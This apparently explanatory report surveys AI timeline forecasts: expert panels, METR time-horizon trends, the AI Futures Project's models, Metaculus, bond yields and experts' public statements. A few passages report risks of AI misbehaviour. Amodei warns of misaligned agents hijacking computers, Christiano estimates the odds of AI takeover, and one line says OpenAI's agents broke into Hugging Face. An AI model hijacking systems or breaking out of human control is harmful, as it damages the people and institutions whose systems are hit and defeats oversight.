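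Readers who rely on the institute's short summaries may have similar trouble elsewhere. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Wave 5 summary differed greatly from the full report on whether AI will soon forecast better than people. The company has an obvious interest in that question, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

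### Harms and benefits

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was about risks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which puts the overall chance by then at about 31%. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so this is mostly a forecast of serious accidents and attacks. Panelists most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

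The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If progress is slow, the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the chances were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. ESPAI's median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment matches the highest of these estimates, even though extinction is far more extreme than the death of a tenth of humanity. This may be partly because ESPAI's question also counts disempowerment without deaths.

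Households are more likely to notice the forecast for online crime. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI for 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion, more than double the 2025 figure, if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

In Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July, panelists forecast the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 to 85 by 2100 with slow progress and to 95 with rapid progress. Someone who is 30 today would be 104 by then, so the ten-year gap between the scenarios mainly affects later generations. Panelists expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay close to its present 5.4 on the 0-to-10 scale used in surveys, however fast AI advances.

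### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists who study AI, growth and technological change. The final sample includes 69 of these economists and 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes. The team also surveyed superforecasters and the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less published than those on the invitation list, and only two came from the group of famous economists. The team weighted the answers by experience and continent to correct for some of these differences.

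The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States around 2050, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Measure | Recent value | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of economic output going to workers | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
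| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is higher than the two other long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for the late 2040s, which are 1.3% and 1.6%, largely because the population is ageing. So the economists do expect AI to raise growth, even though 2.5% looks like business as usual. They don't expect a larger or earlier effect, mainly because new technologies such as electricity have taken decades to spread, and because limits on energy and chips, or trade wars, may get in the way. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they forecast growth far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible.

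By 2050 the economy is 25% larger under rapid progress than in the overall forecast, but the median household's income is only 7% higher. More of the extra output goes to people who own assets.

The economists expect unemployment of about 5% in 2050, or 6% with rapid progress. These figures understate the effect on employment because official statistics don't count people who have stopped looking for work as unemployed. The effect is clearer in the share of adults working or looking for work, which falls by seven percentage points under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues compare this with the slow scenario and attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest is due to ageing.

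Medians also don't show the worst outcomes. The economists' pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario put the chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 at roughly one in seven. In the same scenario, the economists expected blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8%, while the white-collar share stayed near 20%. Superforecasters expected a lower white-collar share of 16%.

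An analysis by Karger and colleagues traced most of the disagreement in these forecasts to the economic effects of capable AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. But assuming rapid progress didn't narrow the economists' pooled range for growth in 2030. The range, which covers 80% of the probability, widened from 0.7–4.6% overall to 1.2–6.4% under the rapid scenario, though it mixes each economist's own uncertainty with disagreement between them.

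A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. A rough calculation from the medians also suggests that raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% adds only about 0.15 percentage points to expected growth in 2050, because even the rapid scenario adds only about one point. A better forecast of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of the disagreement about wages and jobs unresolved.

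The result is more reliable for 2030 than for 2050, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume slow progress until then may still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2045, and the analysis would count that as a disagreement about economics. Some economists also gave inconsistent answers. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% gave an overall forecast too narrow to allow for the rapid scenario they considered possible.

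## Trend models, forecasting platforms and financial markets

Surveys and panels collect opinions about when AI will reach a milestone. Some forecasters instead extend a measured trend until it reaches a chosen level, and some economists try to infer investors' expectations from interest rates. These methods use more data than a questionnaire, but they still depend on judgement about which trend to extend and how far.

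### Extending the time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. To extend it, a forecaster needs a starting value, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / starting value)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach one month (log₂(167/12) = 3.8). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later gave figures of about four months, and METR's original paper found about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

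| Doubling time | Months needed | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 | Spring 2028 |

The choice of doubling time accounts for the whole 16-month spread. Errors in the starting value matter less. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistics, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, so it delays the date by one to two months.

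METR's November update estimated the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at about 40 hours, or one working week. A model released seven months earlier had a time horizon of 12 hours. The increase is 1.7 doublings, which gives a rough doubling time of four months to check against the trend.

That check is rough because METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where METR's fitted curve falls, so a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. METR had the same problem with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, for which it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR thinks that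 upper limit is probably noise from limited test data. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR would have to pay skilled people for weeks to time each one.

Models' time horizons are also much shorter when the standard is stricter than 50% success. Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. In the formula from the first section, those two figures give a β of about 0.58 and a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success. An employer who needs work to be right nine times in ten would therefore get far less from the model than the five-hour figure suggests.

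### Software tasks and whole jobs

AI can handle much longer tasks when the results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on such software tasks is about 20 times as long as METR's, when its author had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon a third to a half as long as METR's. If METR's figure is 12 hours, the same model would manage tasks of about six working weeks in the first case and four to six hours in the second.

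Naam finds a much larger gap at 80% success. He puts the horizon for internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. A "five-hour" task on the benchmark may therefore take a company's own engineer half an hour.

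If the gap between the benchmark and ordinary work stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling the delay would be 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. The Redwood analysis found little sign of rapid widening. If Naam is right, no fixed delay will correct the forecast, and the benchmark will become a worse guide to ordinary work each year.

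A job also includes work that no list of tasks covers. An accountant decides which client's problem needs attention, notices when a request makes no sense, and is responsible for the result. A model with a one-month horizon could have an even chance of completing many month-long programming projects with clear specifications and still be unable to replace her.

### How the AI Futures Project calculates a date

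Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He founded the project after leaving his research job at OpenAI in 2024, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts, and recruited Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI might automate coding in 2027 and then improve itself until it far surpasses people. It drew on a mathematical model that the project has since replaced.

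The current model starts with effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of its algorithms. The modellers project effective compute forward using trends in computing power and research staff. They then estimate how much an "Automated Coder" would need. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The forecast date is when projected effective compute reaches that level.

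*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) outlines two further stages. First AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and then an "intelligence explosion" begins as AI takes over its own improvement. Automation speeds up research throughout, so the later stages arrive sooner. The modellers run the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range that an author considers plausible, to get a probability for every year. Each author then adjusts the result by hand to account for what the model leaves out.

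Most of the difficulty is in deciding how capable an Automated Coder must be. The project first used METR's time horizons for this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that this method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they added two other methods and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

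An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extend the excess over 1. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder and D is the doubling time of the excess, then

months needed = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. In the next table, only today's uplift changes.

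| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The first row uses the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The last two rows use the range from a METR study. METR considered this range too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anyone who doubts the staff's own estimates can add more than two years and still accept the rest of the method.

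The other new method uses revenue. In the project's data, the leading company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The authors extend this relationship and guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo says that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date "independently", which made him slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself. The authors acknowledge in the same post that, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing, they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

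### titotal's criticism and Lifland's reply

In June 2025 titotal, the critic who later analysed the error in LEAP, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was a version of the time-horizon trend in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This total never exceeds 10D, however large n becomes. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. If the target is a horizon of one working month, a model with a one-hour horizon today would reach it in 27 months, and a model with a one-second horizon in 43. The second model's horizon is 3,600 times shorter at the start, yet it reaches the target only 16 months later. With steady five-month doublings, it would arrive 59 months later. The forecast therefore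 depends much more on the assumed curve than on measurements of today's AI.

titotal argued that the authors had given little evidence for this curve and that it fitted METR's past data badly. Parts of the computer code also failed to match the written description. titotal worried that people were making life decisions based on a model that nobody outside the project had checked closely.

Lifland replied the same month. He acknowledged several of the errors and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. An AI that can already complete month-long projects may need few new skills to complete year-long ones, so later doublings could come more easily than earlier ones. And if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which a steady exponential never does.

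This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show that each doubling should be 10% shorter or that the acceleration has begun. By August 2026 the project itself had written that people strongly disagree about how much acceleration to expect and that different assumptions can lead to vastly different dates, which was one reason it turned to uplift. Lifland had also expected the old model to contain mistakes, so his own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030 rather than the model's December 2028.

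The field has no regular arrangement for this kind of work, and in this case a pseudonymous blogger did it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI models as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

When *AI 2027* was published, the dates in its scenario were earlier than its authors' central forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, that median had moved later.

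| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario: 2027) | Superhuman coder | After 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

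The December and April dates for Kokotajlo come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and those for Lifland from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The milestone in the last row is harder than the others, so the forecasts moved earlier by more than the table shows. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and he was the most optimistic of the group about speed.

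Newspapers reported the December revision as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as writing that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The new model's headline dates were May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) says these are about four years later than the previous dates and attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The project's own main explanation was that it now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less than it had assumed. Eleven months later, evidence about this speedup moved the dates earlier again.

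A single forecast year also leaves out the chance of a much later date. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that it won't have arrived by then. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly later on, so each further step should take longer if AI doesn't reach the milestone by the early dates.

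### The November 2026 update

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

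Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the news urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

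Several simple extrapolations supported the new date. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The authors also ran their full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher existed by February 2027.

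That last result deserves the least weight. Before METR's assessment, even the model's most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that match the assessment, so their forecast comes from a small and extreme subset of the model's runs. If the model was wrong about the present, its forecast of what follows may be wrong too. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. Their other methods do not depend on the full model, but most of them use figures from one company.

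The speed-up is also open to dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs can explain much of the acceleration, and who leave open how much AI contributed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the case for acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so it is hard for outsiders to see.

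Responding to the project in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with shorter timelines but still considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less likely than not. He thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has given even later dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, rising to 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and cites METR's trend among his reasons. He expects a further delay before AI is used in even half of those jobs, with a 50% chance that this delay lasts more than ten years.

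The November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A longer or broader delay than the one Anthropic has already announced would push the dates back without proving the model wrong.

### Metaculus

On Metaculus, volunteers forecast thousands of questions and can change their answers at any time. The site publishes a combined forecast that gives more weight to recent answers. Forecasters don't bet money, but the site scores them on questions that resolve. Its two well-known questions about AGI use criteria written before ChatGPT existed.

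The easier question concerns a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest, and score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences. The same system must also do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires passing a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

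Neither question requires AI to do a person's job. A system could pass every part of the harder one and still be a poor lawyer. It could also be able to do most office work and fail because no robot could build the car. Someone also has to run the tests, which may explain why forecasters in July 2026 still put the easier milestone just over two years away, although AI had long since passed the level its exam questions require.

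Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, including for the version with robotics. That would put that harder milestone at around 2030, but by 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032. The forecast for the easier milestone has also moved later, from around 2026 or 2027 during 2023 and 2024 to August 2028 in July 2026.

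The forecasts moved later even though AI was progressing rapidly on most benchmarks. One cause may be the criteria, since progress in coding doesn't help a robot build a model car. Another is that time passed. If forecasters give an event some chance of happening in 2026 and it doesn't happen, that probability has to move to later years, so the median can move later even if AI improves just as they expected. A two-year slip therefore isn't much evidence of a slowdown. Similarly, the earlier fall from 50 years to five was partly a reaction to the sort of language ability that these criteria reward.

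### What interest rates would show

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that an investor who expected AI to transform the world would save less. If AI is about to make everyone rich, people have little reason to give up consumption now for money they will hardly need later. If AI is about to kill everyone, savings are useless. In both cases lenders would demand more interest, so real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. The standard formula is

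r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate and ρ measures people's impatience. The yearly chance of extinction is δ, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The last term, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they grow richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people were certain of 10% growth, it would be 11%.

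Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that, in data from many countries, higher expected growth has tended to go with higher real interest rates. In 2023 they concluded from the low rates on long-term bonds that investors did not expect transformative AI within a few decades.

The argument is strong against certainty that AI will raise growth, but much weaker against a modest probability that it will. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years, and AI then has some chance of raising it to 10% for the next twenty. Under the same assumptions, a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end would have these yields.

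| Chance of the boom | Real yield a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

The yield rises slowly because buyers value the bond's payment most in the scenario where they are poorest, so they price it mainly for the case in which the boom never comes. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would also add only about 0.35 percentage points to the yield.

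At the start of 2026, inflation-linked US government bonds paid roughly 2% a year over ten years and a little over 2.5% over thirty. These yields suggest that investors were not confident of explosive growth in the 2030s, but they are compatible with investors seeing a 10% chance of it. Yields often move by a third of a percentage point within a few months because of inflation, government borrowing or central-bank policy, so nobody could attribute a change of that size to AI. Even a large rise could come from companies borrowing to build data centres, whether or not those data centres ever produce AGI.

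Bond prices also provide little evidence about AGI that has modest economic effects. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth around 2050. With γ at 1, that would add about one point to interest rates then and less to the yield on a bond bought today. If those economists are right, AGI could arrive in 2032 even if investors are pricing bonds correctly now.

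Expectations about AI could even lower interest rates. A worker who expects to lose her job to AI has a reason to save more, and if many workers do so, rates fall. The formula also uses average consumption, which can rise even when most of the gain goes to people who own shares. Low rates therefore don't mean that someone who relies mainly on a salary is safe.

### What share prices would show

Expectations of AI progress push share prices up by raising expected profits, and down by raising interest rates, which lowers the present value of those profits. In the simplest formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the dividend's growth rate. If dividends grow by 2% and the required return rises from 5% to 8%, the gap doubles from three percentage points to six and the share loses half its value. Dividends would have to double to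 offset this. Share prices could therefore rise or fall if investors became convinced that AGI was coming.

High valuations show that investors expect AI companies to make large profits. Scripps News reported in November that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could be the largest ever. Sarma and colleagues regard investment on this scale as a real signal, because the investors are well informed and lose money if they are wrong. But a company can be worth $1 trillion if investors expect it to earn $50 billion a year indefinitely and accept a 5% return. That profit is less than 0.2% of American economic output, and a company could earn it by selling useful software to firms that keep most of their staff.

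## Public statements by experts, and whether they amount to a consensus

Most people hear about AI timelines from a famous researcher or a company head rather than from a survey or a bond yield. A named expert can give reasons for a predicted date, which can't be read from a market price. But the expert may own shares in an AI company, run a rival one, or have a reputation that depends on the answer.

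### The case for the next few years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates and work at machine speed. In January, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people were about to gain almost unimaginable power. He thought this could be two years away, or early 2028, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

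Amodei's main reason is the speed of recent progress. In June, he pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September, when he called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also warned that within six to 12 months misaligned AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If this doesn't happen by September 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that it could.

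OpenAI wants to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). This is a target rather than a forecast. It comes without a probability, and an ambitious target can be useful to a company even if the company misses it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given a much wider range. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he predicted that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "but without much confidence". One of his reasons is that identical copies of a model can share what each learns much faster than people can teach one another.

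In September 2026 Hinton and 21 co-authors published a more specific warning. The co-authors include fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. The leading companies employ a few thousand researchers today. Once AI reaches expert level, a single company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would help build better successors. Qubit mentions modelling in which progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

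The authors also list what could prevent such an explosion: data and computing power are limited, some research tasks may resist automation, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A large training run also takes at least three months, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, two and a half years' worth at today's pace would have to happen during one such run, so the explosion would need either much shorter runs or large gains without a new run. The authors consider an explosion far from certain, according to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

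*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) gives no firm date, but it reports that some "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months. METR's trend suggests similar timing. Going from the 40-hour tasks of September 2026 to projects of three working months takes about 3.6 doublings, which would end in late 2027 at four months per doubling and in autumn 2028 at seven. The paper is therefore a weak independent check on the trend models.

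Paul Christiano expects a speed-up at least as soon. He helped to invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In lectures in November, he predicted much faster gains within a year or two, because AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will be more careful.

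### The case for later dates

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. He thinks AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves before it can plan well. This argument is more convincing for robots than for office work, because AI has recently made progress in mathematics and programming, which require no eyesight.

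LeCun objects to language models, but he doesn't necessarily think human-level AI is far off. In October 2024 he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer. He disagrees with Amodei at least as much about the method as about the year.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led the team behind Tesla's self-driving software, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He had in mind AI agents that a company could use like an employee or an intern. He said existing agents could not learn continually on the job and were poor at using a computer. He had also learned at Tesla that a good demonstration is far from a reliable product, because going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. He said he based his estimate on intuition after some 15 years in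 the field.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues that language models will keep making things up and failing on unfamiliar problems however large they become. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not complete eight or more of ten hard tasks, including writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality, by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. At those stakes the bet favours Marcus as long as AI's chance of success is below 91% (20,000 / 22,000), so we can infer little about his own estimate from his willingness to bet.

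Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They argue that faster invention does little to speed up adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool for longer, even if it is much better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they don't think reaching AGI would by itself mark a turning point.

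Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters have any special evidence. In a 2024 essay on forecasts of human extinction, they argue that AI forecasters lack the usual grounds for a probability. An insurer uses records of similar cases, but there are no earlier AGIs to count. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, and they see no reason for governments to defer to it. Their reasoning applies almost as well to the date of AGI. It applies less to forecasts for the next year or two, which can draw on a record of measured progress.

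The diffusion argument is weakest inside the AI companies. Stan reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, which is far faster than hospitals adopt new tools. Attackers also don't have to wait for their targets to adopt AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though nobody there had chosen to use them. The argument is much stronger for an accountant or a nurse who wants to know when her job will change, since managers, regulators and clients all have to accept the new way of working.

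| Who | Date of statement | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI better than people at essentially everything | Possibly 2028 |
| OpenAI | Target, current in September 2026 | Fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI automates research projects lasting months | Mid-2028, tentatively |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Much faster gains in AI capabilities | By 2027 or 2028 |
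| Hinton | May 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | 2028 to 2043 |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee | About 2035 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Over decades |

Some of these statements are compatible, since Narayanan and Kapoor predict when AI will affect the economy rather than when it will become capable of doing so. OpenAI's target and Karpathy's estimate are harder to reconcile, because a fully automated researcher would be able to work like an employee. The people who gave the later dates did so in 2024 and 2025, so they had not seen the models released in 2026.

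### Money, selection and careers

Anthropic has submitted draft paperwork for a share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Investors who believe Amodei's forecasts will presumably pay more for the shares. Quartz described his January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Some researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than reviewers.

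The desire for investment doesn't easily explain why Amodei wants the industry to slow down. Amodei mentions that critics have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which here means seeking rules that suit the company. An outsider can't tell which motive, if any, lies behind an essay. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic gives up some of its lead by putting off a training run, although a six-week delay is a fairly small sacrifice.

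A statement is also weak evidence if the person would probably have made it anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company head has a 90% chance of predicting AGI within five years if it is coming by then, and a 60% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought AGI within five years was 20% likely should raise that only to 27% after hearing the prediction. If a well-known sceptic has a 30% chance of making the same prediction when it is true and a 5% chance when it is false, the listener should go from 20% to 60%. A change of mind that disadvantages the speaker is therefore stronger evidence than another forecast from someone who has always expected AGI soon.

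Selection can produce a divide in opinion between companies and universities without anybody exaggerating, learning anything new or changing their mind. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the leading laboratories. If 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI soon, and half of those 200 join AI companies along with a tenth of the other 800, then 56% of the company researchers will expect AGI soon, compared with 12% of those who stayed.

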